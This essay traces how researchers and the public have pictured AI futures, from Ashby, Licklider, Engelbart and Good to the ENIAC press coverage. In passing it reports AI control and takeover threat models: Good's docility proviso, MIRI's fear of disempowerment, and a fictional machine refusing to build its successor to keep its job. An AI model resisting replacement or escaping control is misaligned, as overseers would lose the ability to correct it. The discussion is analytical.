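# Amplifying human intelligence or building godlike machines: how experts and the public have pictured the future with AI

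## The competing futures and their terms

Since the 1950s, scientists, company heads and film-makers have described two main futures with intelligent machines. In one, machines make people more capable, and people still decide what the machines are for. In the other, machines eventually surpass people altogether. A third future, in which people join their minds to machines, falls between these two. The dispute began among engineers and mathematicians and has since spread to popular books, documentaries, company statements and government policy.

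Writers use the terms for these futures loosely. "Augmentation", for example, can mean office software or an electrode in the brain, and the two raise different questions.

### Tools, enhancements and mergers

*Intelligence amplification* means using machines to increase what people can think through and decide, while people keep setting the goals. Many writers call it augmentation. The idea began as an analogy with physical power. The driver of a steam engine uses a little power at the controls to direct much more. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) argued that intelligence is basically the selection of a right answer from many possible ones, so a machine could amplify it by letting a person's small amount of selection direct a much larger amount. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, stated the aim more practically, as making people better able to approach a complex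 problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it.

*Human enhancement* means changing a person's own body or mind so that it works beyond the normal human range. In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) count a technology as an enhancement if it improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond what is normal or gives the person a capability that normal humans lack. Treatment that only restores health does not qualify. They allow for hybrids, such as the COVID-19 vaccines, which protect health by giving people an immunity that humans don't normally have.

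Erler and Müller distinguish an enhancement from a mere tool by asking whether the technology alters the person's own physical or cognitive functioning. By this test a calculator is a mere tool, because it does the multiplication for its users without making them any better at arithmetic.

AI advisers are harder to classify. They range from assistants such as Siri to systems that help doctors reach a diagnosis, and most probably fail the test for the same reason as the calculator. But much depends on the design. Some philosophers have proposed a moral adviser that would work out what a user's stated values imply in a given situation and give the user the conclusion. Others prefer a Socratic adviser, which would question users until they had thought the matter through themselves. If those users then reasoned better with the device switched off, their own functioning would have changed, and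 the adviser would count as an enhancement.

Classifying a brain implant requires knowing what it does, not just that it sits inside the skull. An implant that stimulated the brain to sharpen attention would clearly alter its owner's functioning, while one that only signalled a lapse of attention would work more like an alarm clock. Brain-computer interfaces (direct connections between a brain and a computer) that let paralysed patients move a robotic limb belong with the hybrids. Their purpose is to restore an ordinary ability, but patients use them to control a device with thought alone, which no unaided person can do.

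Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" for any technology, whether a tool or an enhancement, that improves a person's decisions or mental performance.

Their test is open to an objection from the *extended mind thesis*, which holds that an object outside the body can become part of a person's mind. Andy Clark, one of the philosophers who proposed it, set three conditions: the person reliably has the object to hand and habitually uses it, accepts its information more or less automatically, and can get that information easily when needed. Someone who carried a moral adviser everywhere on a phone and always took its advice would meet all three. On Clark's view, the adviser's reasoning would then be that person's own, and the distinction between tool and enhancement would disappear for the devices people rely on most. Erler and Müller regard the thesis as controversial and do not rest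 their case on it. The thesis also does little to address worries about dependence, since people who accept advice automatically are the most likely to lose the ability to weigh it.

That worry about mental atrophy applies mainly to tools, and more to some tasks than others. A saver who leaves pension investments to a trusted adviser may lose nothing of value, but someone who can only repeat a machine's reasons for a grave moral choice has failed to develop an important part of themselves. Objections to true enhancements concern safety and unwanted interference with a person's neural processes. Neither kind of technology guarantees that people keep setting the goals. Without touching users' brains, a company could program an adviser to steer them towards the company's interests, and the result would not be intelligence amplification in any useful sense.

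*Merging* means joining human minds to machines, through brain implants or other means, so that people share in machine intelligence. In the best-known case for it, the entrepreneur Elon Musk argues that progress in AI will make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with AI. Erler and Müller think this argument will grow stronger as AI systems surpass people in more fields, but they find it unclear how merging would work in detail and consider the technical obstacles large.

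### Machines that exceed people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined *superintelligence* in 2014 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He left open how anyone would build it and whether it would be conscious. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, does not meet this definition because it was superhuman at chess and useless for anything else. Bostrom would call it a domain-specific superintelligence at most. Companies and their critics also use the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Researchers dispute both what that term means and whether anyone can build such a system, as Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) points out in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*.

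*Godlike machine* is an informal name for a superintelligence too far beyond people for them to understand or control. The documentary *Building Gods* (2006) uses the same image in its title. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, called such a machine an *artilect*, short for "artificial intellect". The mathematician I. J. Good described one supposed route to it in 1965. In this *intelligence explosion*, a machine better than people at designing machines designs still better ones, which do the same. The *singularity* is the supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to people. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

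A superintelligent machine could also amplify human intelligence, because superintelligence describes the machine's ability and amplification describes its relation to people. For example, an AI moral adviser with superhuman ethical reasoning would still amplify its users if they supplied the values and could overrule it. Their freedom to overrule it is doubtful in practice, though, because a user who cannot follow the adviser's reasoning has little basis for rejecting its conclusions.

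### What is possible, what is desirable, and who decides

Popular accounts tend to mix up three questions: whether a future is possible, whether it is desirable, and who should decide about it. A forecast addresses only the first, and forecasts become outdated. For instance, Erler and Müller set aside superintelligence as unlikely in the near term, but many of their web references were accessed in the first half of 2021, and AI has changed a great deal since then. Judgements about desirability do not become outdated in the same way, and they are separate from forecasts, since someone can think superintelligence likely and still deplore it.

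*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) shows how a writer can answer all three questions while seeming to answer only one. It examines two essays from 2024, one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman predicted that everyone could live better than anyone does now. Amodei imagined that most diseases would be defeated and the human lifespan would double. In Barkett's reading, both men place AGI in a story of historical progress, which makes its arrival look both inevitable and good. Both acknowledge risks but remain hopeful, and both put their own firms at the centre of the imagined future without mentioning that these are businesses. A reader who accepts the forecast may therefore also accept, without noticing, a view about who should be in charge.

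On desirability alone, most of the participants in the dispute take one of five positions.

| Position | Why its supporters find it desirable | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify people | People could understand and solve harder problems | The goals, and whether to follow a machine's advice |
| Merge with machines | People would share in machine intelligence and avoid becoming obsolete | Unclear: it depends on how much of the joined mind remains the person's own |
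| Build superintelligence to serve people | It could bring cures, wealth and longer lives | The broad ends, if control over the machine holds |
| Build it as a successor to people | A greater intellect has value in itself, even if people lose their place | Whether to begin, and perhaps little afterwards |
| Refuse to build it | People would avoid the danger or injustice they expect from it | Which systems to leave unbuilt |

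Engelbart belongs in the first row and Musk's argument in the second. Altman and Amodei come closest to the third, although Barkett describes their subject as AGI, not superintelligence. The successor position is the least familiar. Its supporters can agree that humans would lose control in all the ways others fear and still call the outcome good, because they do not think human control matters most.

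People who share a forecast can take opposite positions in this table. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Both foresee intelligence that feeds its own growth. MIRI expects this to produce machines that pursue their own goals and disempower or destroy humanity, and it calls on governments to halt or strictly limit the work. Andreessen expects intelligence, energy and material abundance to increase one another until scarcity disappears, and he treats regulation as the danger. His cycle runs through markets and human inventors as well as machines, so the forecasts don't match exactly, but the two sides disagree less about whether AI will become very powerful than about what that power would serve.

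Andreessen also calls AI an "intelligence multiplier", which is the language of amplification. He uses it to argue for developing AI as fast as possible with as few limits as possible, a policy that does not follow from the idea that people should keep setting the goals.

The third manifesto came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group concerned with the harm that existing AI does to marginalised communities. DAIR rejects the forecast of superintelligence, as either a threat or a hope, but still holds that people may rightly refuse to build a harmful system, even a feasible one. The three texts also differ sharply on who should decide. MIRI looks to governments acting together, Andreessen to entrepreneurs and markets, and DAIR to the communities that a system would affect.

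### Frames and imaginaries

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to *frame* is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", or more noticeable and memorable. Writers typically use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In MIRI's manifesto, the problem is a machine with the wrong goals, the cause is a competitive race to build it, AI laboratories are at fault for not taking the danger seriously, and the remedy is an international halt. For Andreessen, the problem is stagnation, its causes are fear and regulation, optimism is a moral duty, and the remedy is to build.

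A *framing effect* occurs when the considerations an account stresses change people's opinions. In the classic demonstration, which Entman recounts, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. About 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it.

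Accounts of the future with AI usually differ in more than wording, so another of Entman's examples fits them better. In surveys about AIDS, a majority supported the rights of patients when the question stressed civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The two questions brought different considerations to mind. Entman adds that a frame in a text may not influence its readers. A committed civil libertarian, for example, might reject mandatory testing however the pollster framed the question.

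A *sociotechnical imaginary* is a shared, publicly promoted picture of a desirable or feared future that a technology would bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term in 2009 for the visions that nations build around science and technology. Jasanoff widened it in 2015 to include companies, social movements and professional bodies, according to *Shaping the future* by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne. Her definition mentions only desirable futures, but feared ones work in much the same way. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Methodological Pointers* cites *Frankenstein*, which became a common emblem of technology out of control, and *Godzilla*, which helped to define post-war ideas of nuclear catastrophe. A country can also build an imaginary around refusing technologies. The Harvard program describes research on Austria, which has developed a stable picture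 of a nation free of certain technologies in fields such as nuclear power and genetically modified food.

An imaginary differs from a frame in how many people hold it and for how long. One essay or film can frame the future, but it contributes to an imaginary only when institutions and audiences adopt its picture of the future. Barkett analyses what Altman and Amodei wrote but does not measure how readers responded, and so cannot show that the public shares their vision.

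An account of the future can influence the present through funding, law and public consent, and funding is the most straightforward case. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when its value is unproven and its makers must still sustain investment. If the promise attracts money and talented staff, it becomes more likely to come true. Belsunces Gonçalves applies a similar argument to AGI. Because its promoters say it will transform civilisation but give no definite date, nobody can check the promise now, and investors can believe it for longer than they would believe an ordinary sales claim. This argument is theoretical and rests on the promoters' statements, which show what they promised but not why investors paid.

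A picture of the future can give lawmakers an idea of what to regulate. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite the 2023 US executive order, which used a threshold of computing power (10²⁶ operations) as a trigger for regulation. They think the threshold reflects an assumption that more computation brings more capability and therefore more danger. A 2025 order from the next administration instead presented AI as a race for national leadership and regulation as an obstacle. Both orders resemble imaginaries already in circulation, but that does not prove influence, and Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they do not know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

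Public consent depends partly on which options people hear about. Entman gives the example of the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when news reports presented two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably to follow. Reports hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so it won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. Barkett sees the same danger in Altman's and Amodei's essays on AGI, which never mention a slower pace or a different set of builders, even to argue against them. A poll limited to whether AGI will do more good than harm would also leave out these options.

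## Machines that amplify or exceed human thought, 1956 to 1965

Between 1956 and 1965, researchers in Britain and the United States set out the technical case for machines that would amplify human thought and for machines that would exceed it. The worry that machines might surpass people was already familiar. Wilks recalls in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) that the mathematician Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could still cut off its power, Turing said, they "should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Later writers tried to explain how such a machine might work and what people would use it for.

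### Ashby's amplifier

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, wrote that people had built a civilisation they did not understand and that its social and economic problems were becoming urgent. Looking for a genius to solve them would not help much, he argued, because intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He compared this search to the Romans breeding stronger slaves when they needed more muscle power, when the real advance came from engines. A modern workman supplied about a tenth of one horsepower himself and had a thousand available, and an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. That figure is rhetorical, because IQ scores rank people against one another and a score of a million has no meaning.

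Ashby equated intelligence with selection because he thought producing answers was the easy part. Any random process produces every answer if it runs long enough. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if someone reads their left and right turns as a code, produce the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce false equations just as readily. A child who scribbles symbols at random also produces both true and false equations. After learning some mathematics, the child writes fewer equations because they stop writing the false ones.

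Ashby measured selection in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes ten bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one.

Suppose a heating system has 1,024 possible valve settings, and only one of them will hold a building steady at any given temperature. The owner chooses between two target temperatures, which is a one-bit selection. The machine then tries settings at random until it finds the one that holds the target, which is a ten-bit selection. The other nine bits come from the test the machine applies to each setting, not from the owner or the random source, which produces good and bad settings alike. In each trial, the building's actual temperature determines whether the machine keeps the setting, and no one has to intervene.

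Ashby gave the example of a telephone call. He knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

Ashby argued that a designer can choose a device that will do most of the selecting. An obvious objection is that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. Ashby replied that medieval engineers could have said much the same about power, since no machine gives out more work than goes into it, yet most of a steam engine's power comes from the coal rather than the stoker. The designer still has to build a reliable test, which may take a good deal of intelligence. The machine amplifies intelligence only if it can select over a wider range than its designer had to examine.

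To make the selection automatic, Ashby proposed connecting the problem to a device that would keep disturbing the system at random and could come to rest only when the desired condition held. His Homeostat, a machine of four interconnected boxes, already did this on a small scale. When its four needles strayed from the center, it switched at random among about 300,000 combinations of conditions inside the boxes until the needles settled in the middle again. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which combinations would succeed.

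The method's weakness is that it can take too long. A machine that drew from the 1,024 valve settings at random and forgot its failures would need 1,024 trials on average. If it could test half the remaining settings at once, it would need only ten. Ashby imagined a much larger problem, with a thousand components that each had a hundred possible values. Testing every combination at one a second would take a number of years nearly two thousand digits long. If the machine could settle each component separately, it would finish in a little over a day. Searching in a model also saves time. Astronomers found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Ashby had some reason to think that social and economic problems could be split into parts, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question properly, and he claimed only that the method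 might work.

Ashby called his machine an amplifier but said its intelligence would exceed its designer's. People would specify, for example, an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would look for a way of organising society that met these conditions. Its users would choose the goals, as amplification requires, but they might get an answer none of them could understand.

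### Licklider's working hours

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted people to take part while the machine worked. He borrowed the word symbiosis from biology. A fig tree, for example, relies on one species of insect for pollination, and the insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree, so neither can do without the other.

The computers of 1960 were no use for this kind of partnership. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander would formulate his problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week the computer would run for less than six minutes and produce twenty feet of printed numbers, but the battle would already be over. Programmers also had to foresee every alternative, although many problems become clear only as someone works on them. Licklider wanted a computer that could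 expose flaws in people's reasoning while they were still deciding what to ask.

His evidence that computers would help came from a diary he tried to keep in the spring and summer of 1957, recording what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For instance, he spent hours plotting graphs, and then saw the relationship at a glance. Another time he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then a few seconds learning what he wanted to know. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would involve.

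Licklider timed only himself, and he admitted that this could not establish how scientists in general spend their days. He also found that keeping the records took up much of the time he was trying to measure. But if the figure of 15 per cent of the day for actual thought is roughly right, a scientist could do between six and seven times as much thinking if a machine took over everything else.

Licklider therefore proposed a division of labour. People would set the goals, ask the questions, suggest hypotheses and judge the results. They would also handle situations too rare for anyone to have programmed a response. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do other routine work between decisions. Where there were enough data for statistical analysis, they could also make a first assessment of a proposed course of action. Licklider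 thought computers might do some diagnosis and pattern-matching too, but only in a secondary role.

This would require new equipment and new ways of giving instructions. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so many users would have to share it. They would need a surface that both they and the computer could draw on. Licklider also wanted people to instruct computers as they instruct each other, by giving a goal instead of listing every step. A traveller told to get from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, can work out much of the route on the way. Early programs had shown that a computer could devise its own procedures for reaching a stated goal, but they had not yet achieved anything important.

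Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", partly to avoid an argument with other enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, but also because he thought it entirely possible that machines would outdo the human brain in most of its functions. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. On that estimate, Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in human intellectual history. He wrote that people would set the goals, "at least in the early years".

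### Engelbart's system and the brick

Licklider concentrated on the computer's share of the work. In his 1962 report for the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the engineer Douglas Engelbart asked what else would have to change before people could think better. He pointed out that everyone in a modern society already has a great deal of help. He used the term "H-LAM/T system" for a human together with the language, artefacts and methodology in which that person is trained.

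Artefacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language supplies the concepts and symbols people think with, and methodology is the procedures they follow. Training gives people the skill to use the other three. To write a complicated memo, for example, an office worker needs the idea of a memo, something to write with, a way of planning and revising drafts, and practice in using them all.

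Engelbart thought that a change in any one of these could affect the others. He described an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like scanner. When the writer passed the scanner over some typed lines, the machine would type them again, so the writer could make a new draft from pieces of an old one with very little effort. Writers could then put down their thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. They could also keep more elaborate notes and tackle more complicated arguments. A designer who looked only at typing speed would miss most of this benefit. Engelbart expected the personal use of computers to bring much larger changes, and he publicly demonstrated such a system in 1968.

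During the project, people joked that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", Ashby's term. He at first rejected the term because he did not intend to increase anyone's natural intelligence. He later accepted it because the whole system would show more intelligence than a person could without help. He thought intelligence comes from organisation. If an engineer takes a sophisticated computer apart, each layer is simpler than the one above, and no single component contains the intelligence. He thought the same was true of the brain's nerve cells.

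Ashby's amplifier finds the answer without necessarily improving its owner's understanding. Engelbart instead assumed that the key decision would come from the person's own mind, so the rest of the system had to prepare that mind to make it. He admitted that nobody knew how the mind organises what it learns, and proposed experiments to find out which aids worked.

Engelbart suspected that the tools people use to handle written symbols affect both their language and their ability to think. Since it was hard to picture the effects of a better tool, he tried a worse one by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slower and less precise than with an ordinary pencil. Anyone in a hurry had to write larger, and copying the same passage twice tired the hand and arm. Engelbart then imagined a civilisation with no other writing tool. He argued that its merchants and governments would have kept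 records in a quite different form, and that its people would have had less reason to attempt long calculations or carefully reasoned written arguments.

Engelbart's pencil tied to a brick shows how much a bad tool hampers handwriting. That a better tool would improve thinking is conjecture, because he did not measure anyone's thinking, and a very good tool may help less than a bad one hurts. Licklider's diary offers some support, since he avoided questions in his work that needed too much plotting and calculation. But it is also an informal observation of one person, and neither man had yet shown that a computer would improve anyone's decisions.

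### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good pictured a very different future, brought about by an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once it began, people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. The outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

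The full argument comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has one unstated assumption, which appears here as the second step:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. People can build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
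5. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good offered little support for his claim that people could build an ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, because there was an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price, but he gave no calculation. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits and to learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, but said he was speculating and had no blueprint.

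Good also made the step from one better machine to an explosion sound more certain than it is. If people design a machine that is much better at design than they are, it can probably improve on their work, including on itself. But the next improvement may be harder. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the improvements could continue forever without their total reaching twice the size of the first. An explosion requires the machines' skill at design to grow faster than the difficulty of the task, and Good's argument includes no estimate of either. Even without an explosion, people could still be left far behind, because the first machine by definition already far surpasses them.

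Good considered whether a machine might refuse to design its successor. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

His proviso about docility is harder to satisfy than it looks. People are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, but they can rely on its advice only if it already helps them and gives truthful answers. They would have to have that much control before they could learn the rest from the machine.

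Good's paper nevertheless opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that this value could be positive or negative. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make people redundant. Good also wondered whether it could feel pain, and whether its owners should dismantle it when it became obsolete.

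I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. The writer Vernor Vinge later quoted this forecast in *Technological Singularity* and objected that such a machine would be no more a tool of humanity than people are the tools of rabbits.

### Wiener and the monkey's paw

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. His last book, *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), came from lectures he gave at Yale and in Paris in 1962 and appeared shortly after his death, as Crichton noted in a review, *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*. In the preface, Wiener wrote that unemployment caused by automation was no longer conjecture. Elsewhere in the book, he discussed a danger that would remain even if the machines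 worked perfectly.

Wiener explained it by retelling "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 short story by W. W. Jacobs, as Arbesman describes in an essay on the book. A couple own a magic paw that grants wishes, and they wish for £200. The money arrives as compensation for their son's death in an accident at work. The paw has given them exactly what they asked for, but they would never have made the wish if they had known their son would die.

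Wiener had already made the general point in 1960, in a passage that Scientific American quotes. He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The danger therefore arises only when people have given the machine a goal that leaves out something they care about and cannot correct it in time.

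Ashby's economic machine is open to this danger, because his specification would allow it to bring unemployment below 100,000 by expelling unemployed people from the country. He could add a condition against expulsion, but he would also have to think of every other unacceptable solution. Good's hope of giving machines the aim of serving human beings has the same problem, because someone must specify what counts as service. Docility does not solve the problem either, because the paw in the story is perfectly docile and still does harm.

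Licklider's arrangement protects people better because they look at the results as they come in and can change the question, but only if they have time to do so. According to class slides on Wiener from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, the main conflict between people and machines comes from their different speeds. Wiener believed that the human mind would remain better than the machine for a long time, although the machine worked much faster. His warning therefore applies even to ordinary machines if they act before anyone can stop them. Licklider wanted computers to help military commanders who might have no more than ten minutes for a critical decision. A commander with so little time might approve the machine's proposal with hardly any chance to examine it.

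Wiener also did not expect intelligent machines to bring people a life of ease. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he wrote that the machines might help, but only if people used them with the utmost honesty and intelligence. He expected the future to be a harder struggle against the limits of the human mind, "not a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves would wait on people.

### Whether the programmes were rivals

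Licklider and Good saw amplifying people and building machines to surpass them as compatible goals. Licklider expected a partnership between people and machines first, and perhaps the dominance of machines later. Good expected the same order. He wrote that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would probably come from people and machines in a very close relationship, "sometimes called 'symbiotic'".

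Good thought that the partnership between people and computers would help to fund the ultraintelligent machine that succeeded it. He doubted that anyone could raise more than about £100 million for such a machine without building one first, but he thought that by about 1980 the achievements of people working closely with computers might persuade donors to give large grants for further development.

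How long the partnership between people and machines lasts depends on whether people continue to contribute something machines cannot. Licklider treated human and machine strengths as different in kind, at least for the time being. Good used chess to argue that the difference could shrink. Machines are faster and more accurate and people are more imaginative, but much of what takes imagination in an amateur is routine for a master. If programmers can write that routine down, the machine's share of the work grows. Chess is a favourable case for this argument because its rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what winning means. Ashby thought chess a misleading test of a mechanical brain, because a small change on the board can completely alter the value of a position, while most natural systems change more smoothly.

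Engelbart separated the human abilities that training or equipment could usefully change from the basic ones that they could not, and he planned to build on the basic ones. Those fixed abilities limit his system, whereas in Good's intelligence explosion every part of the machine can be redesigned. A person with steadily better tools might keep up with such machines for a while, but the person's basic abilities would eventually hold the rest of the system back, unless the machines stopped improving first.

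The two programmes competed over what to build next. Licklider and Engelbart needed shared computers, displays and working methods, which would be useful even if no machine ever surpassed a human being. Good wanted to build artificial neural circuitry first, and he was in more of a hurry because he believed that human survival depended on the result. Licklider thought the years of partnership between people and computers were valuable in themselves, but he did not argue for prolonging them.

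People could also lose their part in the thinking and still control the goals. Ashby meant his machine to work this way, with people specifying the result and the machine finding it. If Good's argument is sound, human intelligence would fall far behind that of machines, but whether people would still choose the machines' goals depends on his condition that the machines be docile. Licklider said that people would set the goals in the early years, but he did not say who would set them afterwards.

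## The computer in the press and in public opinion, 1946 to 1970

Licklider and Good wrote mainly for other researchers. Most people learned about computers from newspapers, magazines, films and television, and many first heard of the computer as an "electronic brain".

### The electronic brain

On 14 February 1946, the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. Engineers had developed it in secret during the war to calculate artillery firing tables. Martin (1995) recounts in *ENIAC* how the mathematician Arthur Burks told the reporters he would add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button. The machine finished in one second, before the reporters had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would need 30 seconds to reach its target, a calculation that took a person with a desk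 calculator three days.

The organisers had reasons to make the demonstration impressive. Leading engineers at MIT, Harvard and Bell Labs thought ENIAC was a waste of public money, and the university wanted more public funding for its next machine.

Martin, a computer scientist, studied 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947, looking mainly at headlines. She adapted part of the work from her 1993 article *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine*. The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin's headline about ENIAC was "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". Other papers wrote of a "magic brain" and a "robot brain", and the Los Alamos Times called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein". Editors printed pictures of small figures in a huge room of wires and lights rather than a group photograph of the eight men responsible for the project. Martin thought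 the figures looked as if they were serving the machine.

ENIAC did arithmetic faster than Einstein, but the War Department told reporters that the machine did not replace creative thought and that minds like Einstein's would still have to formulate the problems. The New York Journal-American printed this caution in an article headlined "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", so anyone who read only the headline would have missed it.

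Some newspapers were more restrained. The New York Times used the headline "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". Martin's sample may also make the coverage look more excitable than it was. She found the articles among court documents from a later lawsuit, which included the personal papers of ENIAC's co-inventor John Mauchly and another computer pioneer, John Atanasoff. She assumed the articles were representative, but people may be more likely to keep a striking headline than a dull one.

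### Selling an obedient tool

Mauchly spent some effort correcting the press. He told the Baltimore Sun that ENIAC would free scientists from lengthy calculations. When a high school student wrote to him about doing algebra on a computer, he replied that the machine could do only arithmetic. Someone had to decide which steps it should perform, so faster machines would increase the country's need for people with mathematical training.

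The British physicist Douglas Hartree tested ENIAC and described it soberly in the journal Nature. The Times of London then ran an article about it headed "An Electronic Brain". Hartree complained, and the newspaper printed his letter under the heading "A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". But that same month, a British government department announced its own planned computer as "a New Automatic Brain". Alan Turing, who had conceived that machine, rejected any idea that it could completely replace the human brain. He said that the fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism". Five years later, he warned that machines might come to think more intelligently than people.

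When companies began to buy computers in the 1950s, the image of the computer as a brain became a commercial problem. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about it that the historian Charles Yood found in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee to stop thinking, because the company has an electronic brain for that. Before a company bought a computer, efficiency experts usually asked the staff to explain their routine tasks, and many workers concluded that the machine would take their jobs. Managers promised otherwise, but few workers believed them. An employee of one computer manufacturer always called the machine in his building "the monster on the second floor", according to Radio & Television News' *Behind Giant Brains* (1957).

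The industry responded with a public relations campaign that included testimony before Congress. It could point to a 1961 report by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics on 20 companies where a large computer had affected 2,800 employees, only nine of whom had lost their jobs. Yood considers this figure a little misleading. Some companies moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant, so jobs could disappear without anyone being laid off.

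Advertisers also told people that they were still in charge. After IBM machines helped count the votes in the 1960 election, the company ran advertisements that read, "Who won the computer battle last night? You did." The Computer History Museum considers this campaign particularly effective at soothing worried consumers, though it does not say how anyone measured the effect.

IBM did not always present the computer as a tool instead of a brain, and evidently found it useful to impress people as well as reassure them. In the 1940s its president, Thomas J. Watson, insisted on a stainless steel case and blinking lights for the Harvard Mark I, an earlier calculator, to make it look futuristic. In 1955 TIME published an article about IBM called "The Brain Builders", with a cover that showed one of the company's tape drives as a humanlike figure. IBM commissioned a reprint of the issue, according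 to History of Information.

Popular books also combined the two pictures. Despite its title, *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (Berkeley, 1949) expressed a hope for amplification. Berkeley expected computers to lift as great a burden from people as printing had lifted from those who wrote by hand. Halacy (1962), in *Computers*, called his opening chapter "The Machines We Think With" and on the same page referred to computers as "thinking machines".

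The picture of the computer as an obedient tool was also a simplification. From 1952, Arthur Samuel of IBM worked on a program that learned to play checkers. It chose its moves by scoring positions on the board, so Samuel did not choose each move himself. Creative Computing (1977) listed the "obedient intellectual slave" among the myths about computers and described it as more damaging than the belief that they only do arithmetic. People who thought computers could do only what they were told had little reason to expect surprises from them.

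### The scientists' own part

Martin blamed journalists for the myth of the thinking machine and credited computer scientists with resisting it. Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, argue that the scientists helped to create it. They examined Scientific American and the British magazine New Scientist between 1950 and 1975. Researchers wrote for both, and many of the readers were scientists and engineers. They collected 1,240 articles from Scientific American and about 600 from New Scientist, and read about 100 from each closely.

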